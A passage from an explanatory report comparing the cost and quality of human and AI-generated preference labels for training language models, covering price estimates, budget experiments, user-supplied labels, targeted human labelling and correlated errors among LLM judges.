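| 2 | $0.0008 | $0.0013 | 1,700 |
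| 4 | $0.0014 | $0.0025 | 930 |
| 8 | $0.0027 | $0.0049 | 490 |
| 32 | $0.0102 | $0.0194 | 128 |

A developer who used one vote per helpfulness pair instead of 32 would get the same label about 92 percent of the time, for less than a twentieth of the price. The extra votes don't reduce the judge's bias.

Having the model judge each pair more times may not bring the labels closer to people's preferences either. When Lee and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2 judge each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, it agreed with people on 78 percent of pairs. With 32 judgements per pair, agreement fell to between 73 and 76 percent. The team had to add randomness to the model's reasoning to get varied judgements, which may have made each judgement worse.

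Cheaper tokens have encouraged researchers to use more of them per label. Lee and colleagues based their estimate of $0.06 per label on GPT-4's 2023 prices, which were $30 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. Groq's prices for Qwen-3-32B were about a hundred times lower, yet a synthetic summarization label still cost Banerjee and colleagues about $0.02, a third of the earlier estimate. Qwen-3-32B made 32 judgements per label and wrote about 680 tokens for each, whereas Lee and colleagues had assumed two judgements with 61 tokens of reasoning each. With only two judgements, the Qwen label would have been more than 40 times cheaper than the 2023 estimate.

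### How far AI prices are falling

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

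The price of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after AI first reaches it, by 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls by 4.7-fold a year. Prices also fall faster for mathematics than for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold and 25-fold a year for two mathematics tests. None of these benchmarks measures how well AI judges preferences, so the price of equally good preference labels may fall at a different rate.

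If human wages stayed the same and synthetic labels became 13 times cheaper, a human label would go from costing about 127 times as much as a synthetic one to about 1,660 times as much. At the slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, it would cost about 600 times as much after one year. The slower rate may be more realistic for Qwen-3-32B, which dates from 2025.

Cheaper synthetic labels would improve the best plan only modestly. With $1,000 and a five-point bias, making them 13 times cheaper raises the plan's value from about 850 human labels to about 864. With a one-point bias, it rises from about 2,850 to 3,150. The price of human labels matters more. If a human comparison costs 33 cents instead of $1.30, the same $1,000 buys the equivalent of about 3,140 human labels with the larger bias and 4,770 with the smaller one. A developer should therefore get a quote from an annotation vendor before considering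 next year's API prices.

The measured fall in cost applies to a fixed level of performance. A developer who always uses the newest judge won't save as much, but may get a less biased judge, which can be worth more than the extra savings.

### What the prices leave out

The $1.30 covers only wages. In the TikTok study, Prolific's fee added a third to the wage bill, and a similar fee would raise $1.30 to about $1.73. A developer also pays to find and train people who can do the job. Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight annotators and rejected two after a qualification test. One had failed the attention checks, which are questions with a prescribed answer that test whether annotators are reading. The other rarely agreed with the others on which comments were hostile. The £18 listed for the test matches the pay of six people, so it appears to exclude the two who were rejected.

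The team had already run a trial with ten other people, who answered a single question about each comment. They agreed with each other little more than they would have by chance, so the team split the question in two. The $416 doesn't include the cost of this trial.

A developer with a trained team pays only the marginal price of each new label, which was about 4.3 cents per judgement in the main round of the TikTok study, including the platform's fee. If the developer has let their annotators go, they must also pay to recruit and train again. Keeping a small team between projects could therefore make it cheaper to respond when preferences change.

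Human labels also take time. If a team releases a new model every month and its labels take a month to arrive, each batch will cover the previous model's responses. This mismatch is called response shift, and the team may have to pay for more labels or a correction.

AI labels also require work that their price leaves out, starting with writing the instructions. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 the same two questions they had asked people, instead of a single question, the share of comments it labelled hostile fell from 30 to 22 percent, and its average agreement with people across topics rose from 74 to 79 percent. The team needed human labels to find out that the second prompt was better.

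Li and colleagues improved their AI labels by having GPT-3.5 check each response against a known correct answer before comparing it with others. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy rose from 48 to 82 percent. The average price per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, but someone had to supply the correct answers. The team also had people check 500 pairs in each main category. At ¥6.3 a pair, checking one category would cost ¥3,150, more than half the ¥5,920 that basic AI labels cost for all 18,500 prompts.

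Checking a judge properly can cost more than using it. Banerjee and colleagues' small human check covered the judge that scored the finished models, not the one that labelled the training data. Measuring the labelling judge's bias as precisely as in the previous section would cost about $2,600. Spread over the whole helpfulness set, this would raise the price of each synthetic label from about 1 cent to 3.5 cents. For a set of only 10,000 pairs, it would add 26 cents per label.

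For $1,000, a developer can buy 769 human labels or about 98,000 synthetic ones. The synthetic set costs more to train on because it is larger, and neither price includes computing time.

### Labels from users

A company with a popular chatbot can also get labels from its users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers to the same question and asks the user to pick one. The company pays to generate the second answer but doesn't pay anyone to label. The labels are also up to date, and users often know more about their own questions than a hired annotator would.

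But users have no reason to choose carefully. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that the usual quality checks don't work here, because a company can't plant questions with known answers among a user's own or expect the user to answer the same question twice. If some people click at random, the measured win rate moves towards 50 percent. If someone reads the answers half the time and otherwise clicks at random, it takes about four of their labels to estimate a small difference between two models as precisely as one careful label would.

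Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Careful users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless ones should choose each about equally. If μ is the share of comparisons in which careful users prefer the stronger model, and η is a user's attentiveness from 0 to 1, then

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

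Suppose μ is 0.74. Over 50 comparisons, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times, a half-attentive one 31 times, and a random clicker 25 times. These counts typically vary by three or four by chance, so the method can separate fully attentive users from random clickers more reliably than from half-attentive ones. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users, then uses each user's choices to estimate that user's attentiveness. The company keeps the labels from the most attentive users and discards the rest.

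Users' choices alone aren't enough to estimate both μ and η. A user who picks the stronger model 60 percent of the time may be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless with μ at 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few tens of comparisons to estimate μ, so the method still needs some paid human labels.

They tested the filter on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each. When a simulated user paid attention, a reward model made the choice; otherwise, the choice was random. They then trained a model with DPO, either on all the labels or only on those from the 80 percent of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate over the original model from 58 to 64 percent in one test, but only from 67 to 68 percent in another. When both answers came from the same model, filtering didn't help, because careful and careless users looked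 alike. The tests show that the method can find careless users who behave as the formula assumes, but real careless users may behave differently.

The filter could also discard useful labels. The main version of the method assumes that μ is the same for everyone, so a careful user who prefers the weaker model's short answers would look careless. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account. If preferences drift toward the weaker model's style, the first users to change will also look careless, and a filter that relies on an old estimate of μ may remove the labels that would have revealed the change. A company that uses this method should therefore pay for a new estimate of μ from time to time.

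## Experiments that give both sources the same budget

At the prices in the previous section, $1,000 buys either 769 human labels or about 98,000 synthetic ones. To test which source trains the better model, Banerjee and colleagues trained language models on the data that the same budget would buy from each.

The experiments started with three open base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which had learned to predict text but not to act as assistants. Each model then learned either to answer requests helpfully or to summarize Reddit posts. The experiments also included a $13,000 budget for human data, because the smaller budgets buy very few human examples.

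| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic helpfulness examples | Synthetic summarization examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $200 | 153 | 19,600 | 10,300 |
| $300 | 230 | 29,400 | 15,500 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

The main source of human helpfulness data was HelpSteer3, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The human summarization data was TL;DR, a set of comparisons collected for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The synthetic data came from the pipeline described earlier, in which a small Llama model wrote everything and Qwen-3-32B chose the better response in each pair.

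Supervised fine-tuning first taught the model to imitate the preferred response from each pair, and DPO then trained it on both responses. Each finished model answered 2,048 new prompts. An LLM judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compared every answer with the response people had preferred in the original test data. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose the model's answer. The team trained every configuration twice on different samples, and the sources ranked in the same order both times.

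### Synthetic data gains early, human data late

On helpfulness, synthetic data produced most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, while Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6 to 79.4 percent when the synthetic budget reached $1,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the models learned little from the extra examples because one small model had written them all and one judge had labelled them. Olmo's answers also broke off mid-sentence more often, with the rate rising from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. A developer can track this rate cheaply during training, without a judge, as a sign that more synthetic data may be doing harm.

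Models trained on 76 to 769 HelpSteer3 examples stayed close to their untrained win rates. With 10,000 examples, Llama and Qwen passed their best synthetic results, but Olmo still fell short. The best synthetic set was therefore as effective as between 769 and 10,000 HelpSteer3 examples for Llama and Qwen, and more than 10,000 for Olmo. The range is wide because the team tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000.

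Human data did not match synthetic data on summarization at any budget. Olmo and Llama began with win rates near zero and barely improved with human data until the $13,000 tier, where Llama reached 59 percent. Llama's best result with synthetic data was 72 percent. Qwen could already summarize fairly well, and a little human data made it worse.

| Human summarization examples | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
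|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 153 | $200 | 23% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 307 | $400 | 21% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 8,000 | $10,400 | 45% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Qwen needed about 6,000 examples to recover. Even with 12,000, it did worse than it had with a few hundred dollars of synthetic data. The team thinks a small training set disrupted a skill Qwen already had without providing enough data to improve it.

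The small human sets also allowed very little training. With batches of 16 examples and two passes through the data, 76 examples produce about ten updates in each stage, compared with about 1,200 for $100 of synthetic helpfulness data. Ten updates may be too few to change a model much, however good the labels are. The training settings came from an earlier study by the same group, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter's *Balancing the Budget* (2025), which divided a fixed number of examples between supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Fine-tuning alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but with more, the division mattered so much that 5,000 well-divided examples could match 20,000 poorly divided ones. A recipe designed for small datasets might therefore have made better use of the human data.

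The pattern in the results stays the same if a human label costs anywhere from $1.00 to $1.60 instead of $1.30. At 33 cents, the earlier estimate for a quick comparison, $1,000 would buy about 3,000 labels, and Qwen's win rate after 3,000 summarization examples was still only 31 percent. HelpSteer3 labels would probably cost more than $1.30, because three to five people judged each pair and wrote a short justification. If each judgement cost $1.30, the 10,000 examples would cost at least $39,000.

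### Human data that made models worse

Banerjee and colleagues also trained on Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit scores. In SHP, a comment counts as preferred over an earlier comment on the same post if it has a higher score. With enough of this data, all three models did worse than they had with no training.

A Reddit score is a poor measure of helpfulness, since people also upvote jokes and comments that happen to be near the top of the page. The responses are forum comments, so supervised fine-tuning taught the models to write like Reddit users instead of assistants. The team kept only four question-and-answer forums, took one pair per post, and required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score, but this filtering did not close the gap with HelpSteer3.

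It is unclear whether the team also trained on the helpfulness data Anthropic released in 2022. The main text lists it as a training source and places its results between those of HelpSteer3 and SHP, but an appendix says it was used only for testing and as a template for the synthetic data. The main text is probably right, because it reports a specific result. The test prompts came from the same Anthropic dataset, and the synthetic conversations imitated its format and length, which may have improved their test results. But if the Anthropic data did worse than the synthetic data, that resemblance can't fully explain the synthetic data's lead.

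### Why mixing the sources didn't help

A developer might hope to combine the early gains of synthetic data with the later gains of human data. Banerjee and colleagues tried this with $13,000, spending 95 to 99 percent of it on human data. They chose such lopsided splits because synthetic examples are so cheap. If a share α of the budget goes to human data, then

human examples / synthetic examples = α / (1 − α) × synthetic price / human price

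A human example costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic helpfulness example, so spending 90% of the budget on human data and 10% on synthetic data buys about 14 synthetic examples for every human one. A 95/5 split of the $13,000 buys 9,500 human examples and about 64,000 synthetic helpfulness examples. Even at 99/1, synthetic helpfulness examples outnumber human ones by about 1.3 to 1. Synthetic summarization examples cost nearly twice as much, so the 99/1 split buys more human examples (9,900) than synthetic ones (about 6,700).

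In nearly every case, the mixture did worse on average than the better source alone, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's summarization win rate was between 52 and 56 percent for every mixture, compared with 59 percent for human data alone and 72 percent for synthetic data alone. The closest thing to an exception was Qwen on helpfulness, where single runs at two of the splits slightly beat the best human-only result, but the averages didn't.

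Training on $100 of synthetic data alone had produced most of the gain, and the summarization mixtures included $130 to $650 of synthetic data. Adding more than 9,000 human examples therefore seems to have undone much of that gain. Summary length may explain why. Models trained only on synthetic data wrote summaries averaging 92 tokens, while the mixed-data model's averaged 37. Stiennon and colleagues had aimed for fewer than 48 tokens, so the mixed-data model had probably learned the human data's shorter format.

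In the earlier budget model, combining two sources never hurts because the developer gives more weight to the more accurate one. Here every example had the same weight, and the model learned a different way of writing from each source. The team advises developers to choose a single source, but the experiment tested only this simple mixture. Developers might do better by training on synthetic data first and human data afterwards, or by using human labels to correct the synthetic ones.

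Mixing human and synthetic data has worked on other tasks. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) trained models to check facts and answer questions about a text, using eight datasets. They kept the number of examples fixed and gradually replaced human-written examples with synthetic ones. Replacing up to 90 percent usually did little harm, but performance dropped sharply when they replaced the rest. With 5,000 training examples, models reliably did better when just 125 were human-written than when all were synthetic.

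They also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the benefit of 200 human ones. The median was about 16,900 for WANLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and 36,900 for FairyTaleQA, a set of questions about children's stories. At Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness prices, the 200 human examples would cost $260. The synthetic examples would cost $172 for WANLI and $376 for FairyTaleQA, so human examples would be cheaper only for FairyTaleQA.

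Mixing human and synthetic data is easier in these tasks than in preference training. Ashok and May drew both kinds of examples from the same source texts, and each question or claim had a correct answer, so models could learn much the same thing from either kind. Their main tests also used human-written examples, which could have favoured human training data. But human data still had an advantage when they trained fact-checking models on some datasets and tested them on another.

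### Better labels or better responses?

The human and synthetic datasets in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment differ in their responses as well as their labels. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the preferred responses, so a dataset with better-written responses could produce a better model even if its labels were worse.

This may explain much of the summarization result. The summaries in TL;DR came from Reddit users and from 2020 models with up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the test references were summaries of the same kind. A model that learned to write equally good summaries would beat the references about half the time. After 10,000 human examples, Llama won 59 percent of the time and Qwen 52 percent. The synthetic summaries came from a much newer model, which may have written better ones. If people had compared new summaries from that model, the human data might have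 been stronger too.

The human data, HelpSteer3, may have eventually pulled ahead on helpfulness partly because some of its responses came from much larger models. Its responses came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, ranging from 2 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, while the synthetic conversations came from a model with only 8 billion. A developer could get responses from larger models without paying people to label them.

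*RLTHF* (2025) used DPO to train models on the same response pairs with either human or AI labels. On Anthropic's dataset, human labels led to a win rate of 55.7 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for GPT-4o's labels. On TL;DR, the figures were 60.2 and 59.2 percent. With the same number of labels, human labels were somewhat better, even on the task where they had trailed badly in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment. The comparison doesn't show which source is better for the same money, because AI could have labelled far more pairs.

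Banerjee and colleagues also made their synthetic data from scratch, so their experiment doesn't show how much a developer who already has 10,000 human labels would gain by expanding them.

### How reliable is the judge?

Two of the paper's authors compared the evaluation judge's choices with their own on 50 answers per task. The judge agreed with them 72 and 76 percent of the time on helpfulness and 78 and 66 percent on summarization, about as often as they agreed with each other. Because they followed the same instructions as the judge, this comparison doesn't test whether those instructions capture what readers want.

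The summarization instructions may have favoured synthetic data. The evaluation judge was instructed to look for coverage, accuracy and coherence, give little weight to polished prose, and ignore the poster's tone. The instructions for labelling the synthetic summaries were very similar, so models trained on those labels learned much the same standard that the judge later used to score them. Summaries that averaged 92 tokens could also include more detail than references written to a 48-token limit. When Stiennon and colleagues accounted for length in their human evaluations, their models' lead over the reference summaries shrank by about five percentage points.

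Fifty comparisons are too few to rule out a large bias. If people and the judge disagree on 28 percent of summaries, the estimate of the judge's bias has a standard error of about seven points. Comparing the bias for models trained on human and synthetic data would be even less precise, because the 50 comparisons would have to be divided between them. A bias in favour of synthetic data could therefore account for much of Llama's 13-point gap without being detected by this check.

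The team also tried a second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, which agreed with the main judge on 84 percent of helpfulness comparisons and 66 percent of summaries. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence if both share a bias. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that LLM judges favour models trained on data from the same model or a related one. The main judge, from OpenAI, comes from a different family than the Llama model that wrote the data and the Qwen model that labelled it. The second judge is from the labeller's family, so it is a less independent check.

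### When people and AI label the same comments

The TikTok study by Hakimi and colleagues, on detecting hostility towards immigrants, avoids two of these problems. People and AI labelled the same comments, and human judgements determined which classifier was best.

The team collected about 278,000 German comments and used a Llama model to select the 25,974 that concerned immigration. People labelled 5,000 of these, and the team used 3,800 for training and 1,200 for development and testing. GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 labelled all 25,974 comments. The team then trained four small language models on different sets of labels, ten times each.

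The table shows results averaged over the four models. The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the hostile and non-hostile classes equal weight, although hostile comments are much rarer.

| Who labelled the training data | Labels | Cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, random comments | 530 | $44 | 0.691 |
| People, selected comments | 530 | $44 | 0.707 |
| People | 3,800 | $316 | 0.732 |
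| GPT-5.2, random comments | 530 | $0.57 | 0.704 |
| GPT-5.2, selected comments | 530 | $0.57 | 0.706 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3,800 | $4.10 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | $28 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5 | 3,800 | about $11 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3.5 | 24,774 | about $73 | 0.735 |

With 3,800 labels each, GPT-5.2 did about as well as people. The full set of 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels did better than the human labels and still cost less than 530 of them. However, one of the four models scored 0.740 with human labels and only 0.718 with the full GPT-5.2 set. Qwen3.5 did worse than people with the same number of labels and needed the larger set to catch up. As with synthetic preference data, returns diminished, and going from 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels to the full set raised the average score by only 0.011.

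The "selected" rows show results from active learning, in which a program repeatedly trains a classifier and selects for labeling the comments likely to improve it most. The team tried four selection methods, and none reliably beat choosing comments at random. The table shows the most consistent one, which chose the comments with the least certain classifier predictions. Its benefits were small, perhaps because the Llama model had already removed most irrelevant comments. Selection may help more when the original pool contains many irrelevant comments.

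How well the AI labels worked depended on the instructions. With one question about each comment instead of two, 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels led to an average score of 0.706, well below the human result. Using 24,774 labels raised the average to 0.745, which made up most of the loss. A developer can't count on the same improvement with preference labels, because adding more of them doesn't remove a judge's bias.

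Classifiers with similar overall scores also made different errors. Those trained on human or GPT-5.2 labels wrongly flagged about two harmless comments for every hostile one they missed. With Qwen3.5's labels, the ratio was more than three to one. All the classifiers trained on AI labels were more confident when wrong. They gave the wrong answer at least 90 percent probability in 11 to 39 percent of their errors, compared with 2 to 14 percent for classifiers trained on human labels.

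Some errors were concentrated in comments about border control. People considered 33 percent of these comments hostile, while GPT-5.2 flagged 82 percent, including many that criticized politicians instead of immigrants. Removing this topic from the test changed the average score by at most 0.004, because only about 11 test comments concerned it. A developer who checked only the overall score would miss a problem that users who often discussed borders would notice.

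Both kinds of error could be more serious in a reward model. If it confidently gives high scores to a certain kind of bad answer, training may push the language model to produce more of those answers. Checking only the reward model's least confident judgements would miss many of these errors. The developer should also have people check some of its confident judgements, and compare human and AI labels separately for each important topic.

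The case for replacing human training labels is weaker for preferences than for labeling hostility. Hakimi and colleagues could give people and AI the same written definition of hostility. An independent expert agreed with the human majority on 88 percent of 120 comments, which suggests the definition was fairly clear. People choosing between two helpful answers often have no such definition to follow, and may want different things. What they want can also change. The study didn't test how useful either kind of label would remain over time, because its training and test comments came from the same period, January 2024 to September 2025.

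## Experiments that send people only selected comparisons

If an AI judge labels three in four pairs correctly, three in four of the human labels bought to check it will change nothing. Targeted labelling tries to avoid buying these redundant labels. An AI labels every comparison, a program predicts which labels are most likely to be wrong, and people judge only those comparisons. Two studies report getting most of the benefit of human labels this way with 6 to 20 percent as many. Neither study collected new training labels from people, and the savings depend heavily on what each study used instead.

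### Correcting the labels a reward model doubts

*RLTHF* (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback) first has an LLM judge label the whole dataset. In the main tests, GPT-4o did this using a description of the task and a list of criteria. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then uses it to score both responses in each of the same pairs. A program ranks the pairs by the score of the response the LLM chose minus the score of the one it rejected.

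A large positive difference means the reward model agrees with GPT-4o. A negative difference means the label contradicts a pattern in the other labels. For example, if GPT-4o chose the politer answer in thousands of pairs but the ruder one in a single similar pair, the reward model will probably still score the polite answer higher in that pair, and the label will rank at the bottom.

At the very bottom of the ranking, the reward model contradicts the labels so strongly that the program reverses them without human review. People start labelling just above that point. The next reward model trains on their labels, each repeated four times, and on AI labels from higher up the ranking. The program leaves out the doubtful AI labels, along with a wide margin of pairs just above them. The new reward model then re-ranks the pairs, and the cycle repeats.

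The team tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has 161,000 training pairs, and on TL;DR, which has 93,000. They worked on a random quarter of each dataset, and in each round they used human labels for 4 percent of that quarter, or 1 percent of the full dataset. Once they had used human labels for 6 percent of Anthropic's data and 7 percent of TL;DR, the final reward model relabelled everything. The team then used DPO to train a small Qwen model on the relabelled data.

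Accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7 percent to 89.6 percent for Anthropic's data, and from 78.8 to 88.0 percent for TL;DR. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the model's answers after DPO to the same model's answers before DPO.

| Training labels | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
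| Targeted method, with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The paper concludes that 6 to 7 percent of the human labels are enough to match the alignment achieved with a fully human-labelled dataset. With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the targeted method's lead over full human labelling is probably real but small.

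### What stood in for people

This experiment revealed existing labels as the method selected comparisons, instead of collecting new ones. Beforehand, the team trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, so that all the "human" labels matched it. This changed 25 percent of the labels in Anthropic's data and 20 percent in TL;DR.

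The team did this because pairs that annotators mislabeled are hard to tell apart from the difficult pairs that the method sends to people. The reversals probably corrected more errors than they introduced, since models trained on the altered labels had higher win rates. Models trained on the original human labels had win rates of 51.0 percent on Anthropic's data and 59.4 percent on TL;DR. Most of the human labels' advantage over GPT-4o in the previous section therefore came from the reversals.

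But a developer who buys labels also gets the mistakes, and this method repeats each one four times. The altered labels also made the task easier. Labelling 6 percent of the pairs could have directly raised the share of correct labels by at most six points. Accuracy on Anthropic's data rose by 15 points, so the reward model must have generalised from the corrections to pairs nobody had checked. Generalising is easier when the right answers come from another reward model than when they come from thousands of individual choices. The experiment shows that labelling a few well-chosen pairs can recover a consistent standard, but the saving with real annotators could be much smaller.

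### Why this worked when mixing didn't

*RLTHF* replaces some AI labels with human labels but keeps the text of each pair the same, unlike the mixtures that Banerjee and colleagues tested. The model therefore doesn't have to learn two ways of writing. In this setup, even randomly chosen human labels helped a little.

The weight given to the human labels also mattered. In a test that began with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on Anthropic's data from 75.0 to 87.7 percent. Without repeating the human labels or removing doubtful AI ones, the method reached only 75.8 percent, compared with 75.7 percent when it used no human labels. A few corrections had almost no effect while thousands of errors of the same kind remained in the training set.

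The paper reports that each targeted label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much as a random one on Anthropic's data and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. But the random baseline added human labels to the AI ones without the targeted method's repetition and filtering, so some of the advantage may come from how the method used the labels rather than which pairs it chose.

### Choosing by expected error

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, estimate how wrong each AI label is likely to be and also consider whose preference it describes. In their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition, a small model reads a person's profile and predicts the probability p that they would choose the first of two responses. Three larger models make the same prediction, and m is their average. If m is the true probability, the expected squared error of the small model's label is

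m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

Suppose the small model gives the first response a probability of 0.9 and the larger models average 0.5. The score is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81, or 0.41. If all the models give 0.5, the score is only 0.25, although the small model is less certain. A program that selected comparisons only by the small model's uncertainty would therefore choose the second, less useful one. The score also equals m(1 − m) + (m − p)², where the first part measures how uncertain the larger models are and the second measures how far the small model's probability is from their average.

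The method can then weight the score to favour a group the developer chooses and people whose preferences the current labels represent poorly. In the main setting, if the average squared error is 0.25 for one person and 0.15 for another, a comparison for the first person counts about 1.6 times as much. After each choice, the method updates its estimate of how well the labels represent that person, so people lose their priority once their labels improve.

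Ding and colleagues tested this on Roleplay, a set of preferences for described characters, and OpinionQA, a set of opinion survey answers. They revealed 20 percent of the labels and kept the small model's predictions for the rest. The table shows how much of the squared error in the labels each method removed for the African Roleplay characters, with everyone weighted equally. The percentages follow from the paper's label-quality scores.

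| How the method chose comparisons | Label error removed |
|---|---|
| Small model most certain (active preference learning) | 5% |
| At random | 20% |
| Small model least certain | 27% |
| Larger models disagreed most | 30% |
| Highest expected error | 47% |
| Best possible choice, knowing all the answers | 82% |

The team then trained models with DPO on four Roleplay collections and measured how well they predicted preferences in new comparisons. In the setting that favoured both a chosen group and poorly represented people, the new method recovered 75 to 86 percent of the improvement from replacing all the AI labels with true ones. Choosing comparisons by the small model's uncertainty recovered 40 to 49 percent. Choosing at random also did worse than the new method in every test.

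These percentages describe small differences. The method beat BAL-PM, the strongest rival in the training tests, by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a 100-point scale of predictive accuracy, which suggests that the whole gap between AI and true labels was only a point or two. The priorities had little effect after training. On the two collections where the team compared four settings, each measure of accuracy for people in the training data varied by at most 0.13 points across the settings. The priorities did, however, change whose labels improved. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the characters, without favouring poorly represented ones, gave that tenth more than a third of the budget and made everyone else's labels worse on average.

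The Roleplay preferences are also synthetic, so the "human" labels in the training experiment came from AI. The larger models may predict another model's choices better than people's, in which case m would be a less reliable guide with real annotators. OpinionQA draws on real answers, but the team used it only to test label quality, not to train models. In a small follow-up, 13 people ranked answers by how well they suited a described character. On average, they ranked the targeted model about level with the model trained on all the true labels and ahead of the one trained with random choice. However, the fully labelled model came first in 38 percent of rankings, compared with 27 percent for the targeted model.

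*Trace-Aware Routing for Cost-Effective Human–AI Collaborative Labeling* describes a router that can send an item to a person before the AI judge has finished. It monitors the judge's written reasoning step by step and passes the item on once the judge looks likely to disagree with human judgement, which also saves the compute needed for the remaining reasoning. In tests of whether AI-generated images matched their descriptions, the router improved accuracy for a fixed number of human labels. Such questions often have a clearer answer than which of two replies someone would prefer.

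### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random choice with active preference learning while training models of up to 7 billion parameters. The models wrote new responses in every round, and AI judges labelled the selected pairs. The active method chose prompts where the model's answers were least predictable, then pairs with the largest difference in the scores implied by the model. It did not consistently improve win rate over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

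The choice of pairs may be part of the explanation. A large score difference means the model already ranks the pair confidently, and in Ding and colleagues' experiment a method that favoured such pairs removed much less error than random choice. As another reason, Oh and colleagues suggest that a random sample is already informative because the current model's responses are all relevant to its training. Selection did help in one case, when the team trained Gemma-2B to be harmless. Random choice sometimes caused the model's general abilities to collapse, and selection largely prevented this.

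Selection didn't reliably help in Hakimi and colleagues' experiment with TikTok comments either. It seems to help most when the AI makes many errors and something other than its own confidence can locate them.

### A share of the labels isn't a share of the cost

At $1.30 each, labelling all 161,000 of Anthropic's pairs would cost about $209,000, and labelling 6 percent of them would cost about $12,600. But the selected pairs are the hard ones. If they take three times as long to judge and cost three times as much, labelling them would cost about $37,700, or 18 percent of the cost of labelling every pair. People also tend to disagree more about hard pairs. Having three people judge each one at that higher price would cost about $113,000, more than half the cost of labelling the whole dataset once.

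When two answers are equally good, both the AI judge and people will be uncertain which is better, so a human label adds little information. A developer can test for this cheaply by having two people judge each of the first hundred selected pairs. If they agree only slightly more often than chance, many of the selected pairs are probably ties.

Repeated rounds also take time. With weekly batches, the six rounds for Anthropic's data would take six weeks, and the developer would have to train a reward model after each round. *RLTHF* recommends about two larger batches, because smaller ones had no clear benefit. Labelling everything in a single batch reduced accuracy by up to 4.2 points. Ding and colleagues' method needs only one batch, but its three larger models must first judge every comparison. At the prices given earlier, that would probably cost less than a cent per comparison.

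### Errors that no model doubts

Suppose the small model and the larger ones all give the first response a 0.95 probability of being preferred, but a person would prefer the second. The label's squared error is 0.90, but Ding and colleagues' formula predicts 0.05, so the comparison will probably never be sent to a person. Selection by uncertainty or disagreement has the same weakness, because the models are confident and agree with each other.

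Such errors are common among strong judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on preference pairs with trusted labels. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if two judges are each wrong on 8 percent of pairs, the second is also wrong on about 60 percent of the pairs the first gets wrong. Sending people only the pairs on which the two disagree would therefore miss most of the first judge's errors. The correlation between the errors of frontier judges and small open models was only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so most of the disagreements would be the small models' mistakes.

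Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem of shared errors. Frontier judges from different providers shared about as many errors as Google's Gemini models did with one another. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examines confident errors by comparing LLM judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities, on criteria that people had also scored. Where Jev was wrong and most confident, the LLM judges gave the same verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may reflect noisy human scores or different rating habits. Still, passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge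 improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with cut-offs chosen using the right answers.

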